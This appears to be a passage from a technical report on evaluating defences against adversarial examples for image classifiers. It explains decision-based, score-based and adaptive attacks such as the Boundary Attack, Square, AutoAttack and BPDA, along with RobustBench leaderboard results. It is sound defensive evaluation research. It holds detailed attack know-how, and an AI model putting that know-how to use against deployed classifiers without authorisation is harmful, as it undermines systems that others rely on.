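Hard-label attacks cannot measure gradual progress toward a misclassification, so the Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already classifies differently from the original and moves it closer to the original. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The starting image is random noise for an untargeted attack and a real image of the target class for a targeted one.

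At each step, the attack tries a random move that keeps the distance to the original image the same. If the model still gets the image wrong, the attack tries a small move towards the original. It undoes any move that makes the model's answer correct.

In a two-pixel example, the original image is at (0, 0), and the model is wrong whenever the first value is above 3. The attack starts at (4, 4), a distance of 5.66. It rejects a sideways move to (2.9, 4.86) because the model would be correct there. It accepts a sideways move to (4.8, 3.0), where the model is still wrong, and then a move 10% closer to the original, to (4.32, 2.7), which reduces the distance to 5.09. After many such moves, the image approaches (3, 0), the nearest point on the boundary.

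The attack adjusts its own step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, the model should still misclassify the input after about half of them. The attack shortens the sideways steps if this share is much lower than half and lengthens them if it is around half or higher. It has converged when the steps towards the original input shrink to nearly zero.

Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack could match good gradient attacks. On one undefended ImageNet network, the median squared distance between its adversarial images and the originals was less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, though a third larger than that of DeepFool, another gradient attack. However, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed as many gradients, and DeepFool needed fewer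 than 50 network runs and gradient computations combined.

Using only the predicted labels, the Boundary Attack found close adversarial examples for networks protected by defensive distillation, where FGSM failed completely. On MNIST, these examples were only about 8% farther from the original images than those for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, they were about 50% farther, which could reflect a small real gain in robustness or a search that had not fully converged.

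Later hard-label attacks use fewer queries. Many look for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and spend most of their queries measuring the distance to the boundary in each direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these measurements by testing two directions at the same distance. If the model misclassifies the input in one direction but not the other, the boundary is closer in the first, so the attack can compare the two without measuring the exact distances.

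### How many queries to allow

Published query counts range from one to more than a million. The table shows how much they depend on the attacker's access, the target and the aim of the attack.

| Attack | Target | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Undefended ImageNet network (VGG-16) | Median of 1, average of 31 |
| Square | Undefended ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | Median of 11, average of 73 |
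| SPSA | Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 2,048 to bring accuracy below 5% |
| Square, 50 runs | Adversarially trained MNIST networks | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Boundary Attack | Undefended ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | Average of 1,200,000, until convergence |

The median of 1 means that the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded. Counts like this come from undefended networks and are a poor guide to how long to run an attack on a defence, because a network that resists most changes has fewer and smaller regions of adversarial examples.

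Average query counts can also mislead, because they usually include only successful attempts. Under an ℓ2 budget on one ImageNet network, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square 1,100. Square's average included many harder images, because Square failed on only 7.1% of images while SimBA failed on 35.5%. When the two were compared with a third attack on images where all three attacks succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square 352. The evaluator should therefore report the query limit and failure rate along with the average.

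The convergence checks for gradient attacks also apply to gradient-free attacks, with queries in place of iterations. Random-search attacks also need several restarts, because an early random change that happens to improve the objective can lead the search to a poor solution.

### When the gradient-free attack wins

Croce and Hein's 2020 results include examples of a normal result and an alarming one. One is for the Carmon network, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019), which was adversarially trained with extra data. The other is for the defence from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao and colleagues, 2020). Both are CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at a budget of about 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

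| Attack | Carmon network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 89.69 | 79.28 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.74 | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 59.54 | 32.34 |
| FAB, targeted | 60.12 | 79.28 |
| Square, 5,000 queries | 66.63 | 20.44 |
| All four, worst case for each image | 59.53 | 18.50 |
| Reported by the defence's designers | 62.5 | 52.4 |

On the Carmon network, Square was the weakest attack, as expected of an attack with less information. The four attacks together lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points more than the targeted DLR attack alone, a difference of one image out of 10,000. Square therefore succeeded on at most one image where the targeted DLR attack failed, which is good evidence that the gradient attack was working properly. The network now ranks 36th on RobustBench, but its robust accuracy there is still 59.53%.

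On the k-winners-take-all network, Square reduced accuracy almost 12 points further than the best gradient attack in the table did. The defence replaces the usual activation function, which processes each of a layer's values separately, with one that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer computes 5.00, 4.99 and 1.00 and k is 1, for example, it passes on (5.00, 0, 0). Raising the second value by 0.02 changes this to (0, 5.01, 0). The next layer then receives a completely different input, and an attacker could not have predicted this from the gradient before the change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that Xiao and colleagues intended the function to mask gradients.

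Their own tests used several gradient attacks and a transfer attack that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes as weak. Square exposed the problem by using the defended model's outputs to guide its search, which none of these attacks did.

Square's 20.44% was itself far too high. Croce and Hein ran it again with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, which left 8.0% accuracy on 500 images. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, from 30 restarts of Square and one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. An adaptive attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* left only 0.16%. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, this attack used PGD with 400 iterations and an averaging technique to better estimate the gradient. It ran on a different network with the same defence, so the better attack may not account for the entire drop from 7.40% to 0.16%.

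A defence can still be robust when a gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks against it. Square was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, although on one it tied with the targeted DLR attack at 0.00% robust accuracy. One of the other eight networks has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced this network's accuracy to 94.88%, and Square reduced it to 93.97%. The gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but the network was robust on more than 93% of images. A better result from Square therefore shows a fault in the gradient attacks, and the evaluator still has to find out how large that fault is.

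### Robust or merely obscure

Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks to test whether five published defences were robust or merely what they call "obscure", meaning that a given attack fails to find their adversarial examples. Before running the experiments, they predicted from the design of each defence that the original attacks would miss adversarial examples for every defence except adversarial training. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

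| Defence | Original kind of attack | Accuracy | Stronger or alternative attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Transfer from the undefended network | 15 | SPSA | 0 |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Transfer from the undefended network | 75 | SPSA | 10 |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | Transfer from the undefended network | 75 | PGD on the whole defence | 0 |
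| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Attack on 21 fixed versions of the defence | 36 | Gradient steps over fresh random versions | 1 |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 47 | SPSA | 51 |

Their predictions were right in all five cases. The denoiser had won a 2017 defence competition against more than 100 attacks, but the attackers hadn't known which defence they were facing.

Only JPEG compression and PixelDefend needed a gradient-free attack. PixelDefend uses a generative model to adjust each image before classification, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long process. SPSA avoided the problem by treating the whole defence as a single function. The denoiser has usable gradients, and ordinary PGD defeated it. A gradient-free attack is therefore not a substitute for a proper white-box attack on the complete defence.

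The JPEG result also counts against Alzantot and colleagues' claim that attacks based on gradient estimation cannot be applied directly to defences with non-differentiable steps. The exact gradient of JPEG compression is useless, but SPSA compares images a finite distance apart, which can fall on different sides of a rounding step. If δ is too small, both images may produce the same output, giving an estimate of zero, so the evaluator should try several values.

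PixelDefend's robustness figure of 10% may still be too high. The defence is so slow that Uesato and colleagues could test it on only 100 images, and they warn that a search using more computation might find more adversarial examples. Evaluators should be wary of robustness figures for any defence that is too slow to attack thoroughly.

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks. This may not hold for every data set, since Croce and Hein found that Square beat Auto-PGD on adversarially trained MNIST networks.

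### Where gradient-free attacks fail

Randomised defences are the most common obstacle to gradient-free attacks. Suppose a change to the image lowers the true margin by 0.01, but random noise in the defence moves each reading by about 0.05 (one standard deviation). A single comparison of the old and new images then detects the improvement only about 56% of the time. Averaging 20 readings of each image raises this to about 74%, but takes 20 times as many queries. Random search has a further problem, because a reading that is low only by chance becomes the value that later images have to beat.

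Croce and Hein averaged over 20 readings when they ran Square on randomised defences, but they allowed only 1,000 steps to save time. On one randomised ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy, accuracy fell to 78.61% under Square and to 48.81% under Auto-PGD with averaged gradients. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered difficulty with randomised models the main weakness of gradient-free attacks. When one of these attacks fails on a randomised defence, the evaluator should repeat it with the random numbers fixed. If it then succeeds, noise probably caused the first failure.

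Score-based attacks also fail if the defence hides small changes in the scores. If a system rounds confidence to the nearest 10%, a perturbation that lowers the unrounded confidence from 93% to 92% leaves the reported value at 90%, so the attack may discard a useful change. In a white-box evaluation, the evaluator can avoid this by giving the attack the unrounded logits. Otherwise, a hard-label attack is the natural choice because it uses only the predicted class, which rounding rarely changes.

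Hard-label attacks have an advantage on networks whose scores are almost constant around each original image. Brendel and colleagues note that some training methods produce such plateaus, which defeat attacks that use exact or numerically estimated gradients. The Boundary Attack, a hard-label attack, starts far from the original image and follows the decision boundary, so a plateau around the original affects it much less.

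A query limit can also stop any of these attacks. Suya and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker may have few queries, including rate limits, cost and the risk of attracting attention. But some attackers have no limit, such as those running an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware. If a defence is meant to resist only attackers with, say, 1,000 queries, the evaluation can reasonably stop at 1,000. In a white-box evaluation, a query limit only saves the evaluator computing time, so an attack that runs out of queries shouldn't count in the defence's favour.

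### Random noise

The simplest gradient-free method is to try many samples of random noise within the budget and check whether any of them makes the model err. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with noise well outside the budget and, after each success, looking only for adversarial examples closer to the original. They recommend doing this for about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples for each. If this finds adversarial examples that other attacks missed, those attacks need improving.

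Failing to find an adversarial example through random trials is very weak evidence of robustness. A million trials would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-billion failure described earlier, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about three billion. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, however rare, and can search for it deliberately.

Random noise is much weaker than the Square Attack because each sample starts again from the original image, whereas Square builds on every change that helped. The linear model from the start of the report shows roughly how much such progress matters. With a budget of 0.031 and 3,072 weights of size m, the best of a million random perturbations would typically move the score by about 8m. A single SPSA step based on 512 queries would move it by about 22m, and a step along the exact gradient signs by 95m.

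## General-purpose attacks: ready-made ensembles and broad tests

Running each kind of attack well takes time and judgement. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidance could get their evaluations wrong, and concluded that the field needed a test that required no tuning. General-purpose attacks, both ready-made ensembles and broad tests such as rotation, are meant to meet this need.

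### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble, is by far the most widely used. It runs four attacks in a fixed order.

| Attack | Fixed settings |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted, one run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| Square | One run of 5,000 queries |

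The evaluator supplies the model, the images, the distance and the budget, and everything else stays the same for every model and data set. The nine target classes are the wrong classes that score highest on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Skipping images that are already broken saves time. But if Square runs only on the images left over from three gradient attacks, the evaluator doesn't learn how well it would have done alone, and may miss signs of gradient masking like those in the Stable Neural ODE results. The published code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), has an option to run every attack on every image, which is worth using on at least part of the test set.

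The code requires a model that returns logits and accepts pixel values between 0 and 1. If the model returns probabilities instead, the gradient attacks will be weaker, because converting logits to probabilities flattens the gradient wherever the model is confident.

### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception had a robust accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack and a published figure of 52.81%. Its designers obtained the published figure with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

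These results show how poor many published evaluations were, as well as how good AutoAttack is. Its four attacks differed greatly when run alone. The table uses Croce and Hein's results to show how often each attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and how far it fell short of the best of the four on its worst model.

| Attack | Models where it beat the published figure | Largest shortfall |
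|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The figure for Square seems too low. Square left 88.55% accuracy on one network in an appendix to the same paper, while the targeted DLR attack left 0.01%, a shortfall of almost 89 points.

The attacks failed worst on different defences. The cross-entropy attack failed on the Pang network, where the other gradient attacks succeeded completely. FAB failed on the k-winners-take-all network, where Square did best. An evaluator using only one of these attacks would have been badly wrong about at least one defence. Even the targeted DLR attack, the most reliable of the four, once gave a robust accuracy almost 12 points too high.

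Combining attacks also helps when they do about equally well but succeed on different images. On one network by Wang and Zhang, accuracy was 29.73% under the targeted DLR attack, 29.10% under FAB, and 26.93% under all four attacks together. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, though, accuracy under the full ensemble was less than 0.3 points lower than under its best single attack.

The shortfalls compare each attack only with the other three, so they cannot reveal adversarial examples that all four missed. Longer runs of Square found many of these for the k-winners-take-all network. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack.

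### Whether all four attacks are necessary

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the attack success rate as they added each attack. The table shows results for two of their models, a strong adversarially trained network and a sparse network known to mask its gradients. Success rates are percentages, and the time is the total for the adversarially trained network on one GPU.

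| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained | Gradient-masking | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6 | 64.3 | 74 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2 | 75.6 | 556 |
| + FAB, targeted | 32.2 | 75.6 | 1,258 |
| + Square | 32.2 | 86.5 | 2,449 |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square took more than three quarters of the time and found nothing new. On two other adversarially trained networks, each of the two added at most one image in 1,000. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two versions of Auto-PGD are enough for models that don't mask their gradients.

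An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance whether a model masks its gradients. Square added almost 11 points on the network that masked them, so leaving it out to save time removes the attack most likely to reveal masking. The case for dropping FAB is stronger, although in 2020 it was the best single attack on several CIFAR-10 networks, including the Atzmon network. At the speed in the table, the full ensemble would take nearly seven hours on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is a short time compared with training such a network.

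Shortened versions of AutoAttack also make results harder to compare. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used Auto-PGD with its two losses, plus Square, on a fixed quarter of the test set, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the published ones for the same models. The weaker ensemble could explain this, but so could chance, since the standard error for 2,500 images is about 0.9 points. A half-point gain measured this way over a figure from the full test would therefore not show that a model is more robust.

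### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) made AutoAttack the standard test for the *RobustBench* leaderboards. They evaluate each model independently of its designers, and require a public paper and a copy of the trained model. They temporarily accept figures from designers who haven't shared the model, but mark those figures as unverified.

To make a fixed test reliable, they exclude three kinds of defence:

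- **Models whose gradients are generally zero.** These require gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or approximate gradients, which someone has to choose for each defence.
- **Models that use random numbers.** Their answers can change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different. Averaging gradients over many draws often helps but isn't always enough.
- **Models that run an optimisation loop for each input.** Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attacks on such defences usually need a hand-made loss.

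Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, but they accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore no evidence against it. AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences, which runs Auto-PGD with two losses and averages each gradient over 20 draws, but RobustBench doesn't use it for ranking.

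#### The warning flag and the "best known" column

AutoAttack can give a misleading result even for a defence that meets all three conditions, so since September 2021 its code has included automatic checks. One prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images in a test set of 10,000) beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. RobustBench shows the result in a separate column. The k-winners-take-all network and the Stable Neural ODE defence are both flagged, but about a third of the CIFAR-10 entries, mostly older ones, are marked "unknown".

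RobustBench also lists the best known robust accuracy, which counts an image as robust only if it withstands AutoAttack and every other attack reported for that model. This column is the more useful one because the extra attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. The table shows three cases where designers added a component to an existing CIFAR-10 network, with accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255.

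| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson network | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
| The same with an ODE layer | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse is a component that simplifies the signals inside a trained network. In all three cases, AutoAttack suggested a gain of 1.0 to 4.7 points, but a further attack brought the best known figure below that of the original network. The further attack on the ODE layer was a transfer attack, and the one on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for that component. As with the ODE layer, this removes the evidence that MeanSparse helps but doesn't prove that it does harm.

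Neither MeanSparse network is flagged. The flag depends on Square finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, and here Square evidently missed them too. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses a separate test for gradient masking, which detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. The lack of a warning from either test is therefore weak evidence that an AutoAttack result is accurate.

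#### The current leaders

The Bartoldson network, from a 2024 study of how robustness improves with scale, led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 with a best known robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested at this budget had a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

The top of the table seems to have changed little since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists the Bartoldson network first. A month later, in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. Bunzel names the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%, which is its AutoAttack accuracy rather than its best known robust accuracy.

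Bunzel mainly studies how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but not that of an undefended counterpart. For 41 of the 98 models, Bunzel found published clean accuracies for undefended models with exactly the same architecture, and the defended versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate. Comparing defences only with each other would not show this loss.

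### How far to trust an AutoAttack result

Carlini and colleagues consider evaluation with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". The maintainers of RobustBench welcome adaptive attacks, but argue that a standard test can accurately estimate robustness for most models that satisfy their restrictions.

RobustBench's own figures suggest that both are partly right. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack result. For 11 of these, the designers had added MultiTargeted, another strong attack, to AutoAttack, and the difference was at most 0.13 points. All 11 are adversarially trained networks with no unusual component.

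The other five models lost between 0.37 and 11.1 points, and all had unusual designs: the k-winners-take-all activation, the ODE layer, MeanSparse (twice) or a mixture of two networks. The accuracy measured by AutoAttack is therefore probably close to what the best current attacks would give for a plain adversarially trained network, but it could be much too high for a defence that adds a new mechanism. The other 82 models have no lower figure on record, but this may only be because nobody has attacked them further.

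AutoAttack leaves several gaps for the evaluator to fill. Its four attacks include no hard-label attack and none that uses a substitute model. Its losses are fixed, so its gradient attacks can optimise the wrong objective, as standard attacks did against the defence with dummy classes. Its searches are also fairly short.

AutoAttack's popularity is also a problem because designers who know that reviewers will run it may keep adjusting a defence until it does well against those four attacks, even if they don't intend to exploit the attacks' weaknesses. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly to guard against this.

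Finally, each run covers only one distance, which can be ℓ∞, ℓ2 or, since March 2021, ℓ1. It doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who rotates the image, adds fog or chooses a different distance. This limit matters if a defence's designers claim that it makes a model robust in general, but not if they claim only robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

### Broad tests for claims of general robustness

For such defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with three easy tests: rotations and translations, common corruptions, and Gaussian noise of increasing strength.

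#### Rotations and translations

Rotating and shifting an image involves only three numbers (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift), so the evaluator can try a grid of combinations. For a CIFAR-10 image, angles from −30° to 30° in steps of 2° and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 31 × 7 × 7 = 1,519 versions. The image counts as robust only if the model classifies every version correctly. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it.

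Trying one random rotation per image is a much weaker test than exhaustive search. If a model fails on 2% of the grid for every image, its measured accuracy will be about 98% with random rotations but 0% with exhaustive search. The range must also be small enough that the true label doesn't change, especially for handwritten digits, where a rotated 6 can become a 9.

#### Common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. RobustBench has leaderboards for both, and in May 2022 Croce and colleagues extended the ImageNet leaderboard with more realistic corruptions that account for a scene's three-dimensional shape.

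The usual score is the average accuracy over all kinds and severities of corruption, without a search for the worst corruption of each image. This average can hide a serious weakness. A model with 95% accuracy on 14 kinds of corruption and 10% on the fifteenth would still average 89%, so the evaluator should report the accuracy on each kind separately.

#### Growing Gaussian noise

The noise test adds an independent random number to every pixel value and gradually increases the standard deviation. The evaluator plots accuracy against noise strength for the defended model and an undefended one. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarially robust models tend to withstand noise better than ordinary ones, so if the two curves are nearly the same, the claim of general robustness is doubtful. This test has a different purpose from random noise within the budget, which checks whether other attacks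 have missed something.

#### Why the defender must not train on them

These tests represent all the changes that a defence's designers did not foresee. If the designers train the model on rotated images, a good result on rotations shows that the model has learned about rotations, but it is no longer evidence of how the model handles unforeseen changes. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against training on the tests directly.

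The evaluator should read the training code, because the overlap may be accidental. Many CIFAR-10 training scripts randomly shift images by a few pixels to improve ordinary accuracy, and a translation test of the same size would be uninformative for a model trained this way. Comparing the defended model with an undefended one trained with the same random shifts helps separate the effect of the defence from that of the shifts.

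#### What a pass or a failure means

Failing a broad test doesn't refute a norm-bounded robustness claim, because the test's changes to the image are usually far outside the budget. Shifting an image by a single pixel can change a pixel next to an edge from black to white, a change about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, or 11 times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A failure still counts against a claim of general robustness if a person could still recognise the image.

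Passing these tests is weak evidence for either kind of claim. Corruption and noise tests sample from a fixed list of changes, and a model can handle nearly all such samples correctly and still have many adversarial examples. The exhaustive rotation test searches for a worst case, so passing it is good evidence of robustness, but only to rotations and shifts within the range tested.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

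A more demanding approach keeps the variety of a corruption test but searches for the worst version of each change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Its fog attack, for instance, uses gradients to adjust the parameters that generate artificial fog until the model makes a mistake. They found that random versions of their new attacks had little effect on classifiers, but optimised versions caused confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes in the snow attack were fainter than the random ones.

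The benchmark uses six attacks: fog, snow, a textured pattern called Gabor noise, elastic warping, changes made in JPEG's compressed format, and ℓ1 changes. To put attacks of different strengths on one scale, it scores a model against attack A at six sizes, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_6$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

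Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that a standard network reaches after adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 means that the model is as accurate under the attack as the adversarially trained network, and a score of 50 means that it is half as accurate. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

Testing distortions of several sizes is important. One network trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist small elastic warping well, but tests with larger warping showed that little of its ℓ2 robustness had carried over.

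Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows some of their results, with training budgets given on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
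| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 32 increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks by 16 points but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by more than 10. An evaluator who ranked these networks by ℓ∞ robustness would have preferred some that were worse against unforeseen attacks. The loss of clean accuracy does not by itself explain the lower score, since the network trained with the largest ℓ2 budget in the table had even lower clean accuracy and one of the highest scores against unforeseen attacks.

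Kang, Sun and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because a network given ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4 scored three times as high as an ordinary network. But even the best network in the table did only about half as well as networks trained against each specific attack.

All of ImageNet-UA's attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could score undeservedly high. A good result therefore needs the same checks as any other white-box result. Six attacks are also a small sample of what an attacker might invent. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, expanded the benchmark with 18 new attacks. However, *Position* (2024), a paper on open problems in this area, points out that their evaluation used only eight attacks at three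 strengths, to keep the computation manageable on ImageNet.

*Position* also notes that there is little theory about when robustness to one attack should extend to another. Until there is more, an evaluator cannot infer from a model's robustness to fog and snow that it will resist, say, a sticker placed on the object. Most research on unforeseen attacks has also focused on changes people can barely see, whereas stickers and bad weather are plainly visible.

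### Several threat models at once

An attacker may also be able to choose between different kinds of change, and will then use whichever works on each image. The evaluator must therefore compare results image by image, as with direct and transfer attacks. A model with 70% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 60% under ℓ2 attacks could classify anywhere from 30% to 60% of images correctly under both.

The difference can be large on real models. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points, which appears to be the accuracy lost when the attacker can choose among several distances. The models' designers had generally claimed robustness only to ℓ∞ changes, so the gap doesn't refute their claims. But it does make a high place on an ℓ∞ leaderboard poor support for a claim of general robustness. To support that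 claim, the evaluator should report accuracy under each kind of change, with its size limit, and accuracy when the attacker may choose among them.

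## Adapting the attacks to the defence

AutoAttack's results are least reliable for defences that add a new mechanism, because Croce and Hein did not design its four attacks for that mechanism. Adding more standard attacks doesn't always help, because gradient, transfer and score-based attacks may all rely on the same loss even though they use different information about the model, and a defence can make that loss useless.

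An adaptive attack avoids this because the evaluator designs or alters it for the defence under test. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should build it after the defence is complete and that only the threat model should limit it. They compare this attack to the final evaluation of a model on test data. If the designers change the defence afterwards, the evaluator has to adapt the attack again.

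### Finding what stops the standard attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is the most detailed guide to adapting attacks to a defence. In it, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences and described their failed attempts as well as the successful ones. They kept each attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent and added complexity only when simpler attacks had failed.

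The first attack to try is a plain white-box attack on the complete system. One of the thirteen defences compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it. Its designers had attacked the classifier alone and then checked whether compression removed the perturbation. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change 55 pixels. The compression is fully differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the compression and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

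If that attack fails, the evaluator can examine the components separately. A "generative classifier" from 2019 combines three networks, random sampling and four separate terms in the score for each class. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone, with ten times as many random samples as the defence normally uses, cut the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. (A separate detector caught 10–20% of these images, and evading it took further work.)

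A defence sometimes looks robust only because the attack was poorly tuned. One ensemble trained for diverse predictions had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, measured using attacks with only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different gradient attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary, lowered it to 0% after a few more repeats. An evaluator should therefore check that the ordinary attack has converged before designing a new one.

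### Approximating a missing gradient

When a component has no useful gradient, the usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. A network computes its output in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass, which goes through the same components in reverse. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the component with a similar one that has a useful gradient.

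Many defences process the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f, and g changes the image only slightly. The simplest replacement for g is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker processes the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed one.

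Suppose g rounds a pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, and the classifier is correct as long as the rounded value is below 125. The correct class's lead is (125 − g(x))/10. The original value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Rounding is flat around 120, so the exact gradient is zero and PGD never changes the pixel. BPDA treats the rounding as the identity and gets a gradient of −0.1, so the attack raises the pixel value to reduce the lead. The first two steps reach 122 and 124, which still round to 120, but the approximate gradient remains −0.1, so the attack keeps raising the value. The third step reaches 126, which rounds to 130, and the classifier makes a mistake.

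Athalye and colleagues found that the replacement often has to be used only in the backward pass. Using it in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. BPDA also often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because the approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step.

BPDA also reversed the apparent gain from MeanSparse on RobustBench, lowering the larger network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes the gradient for those values.

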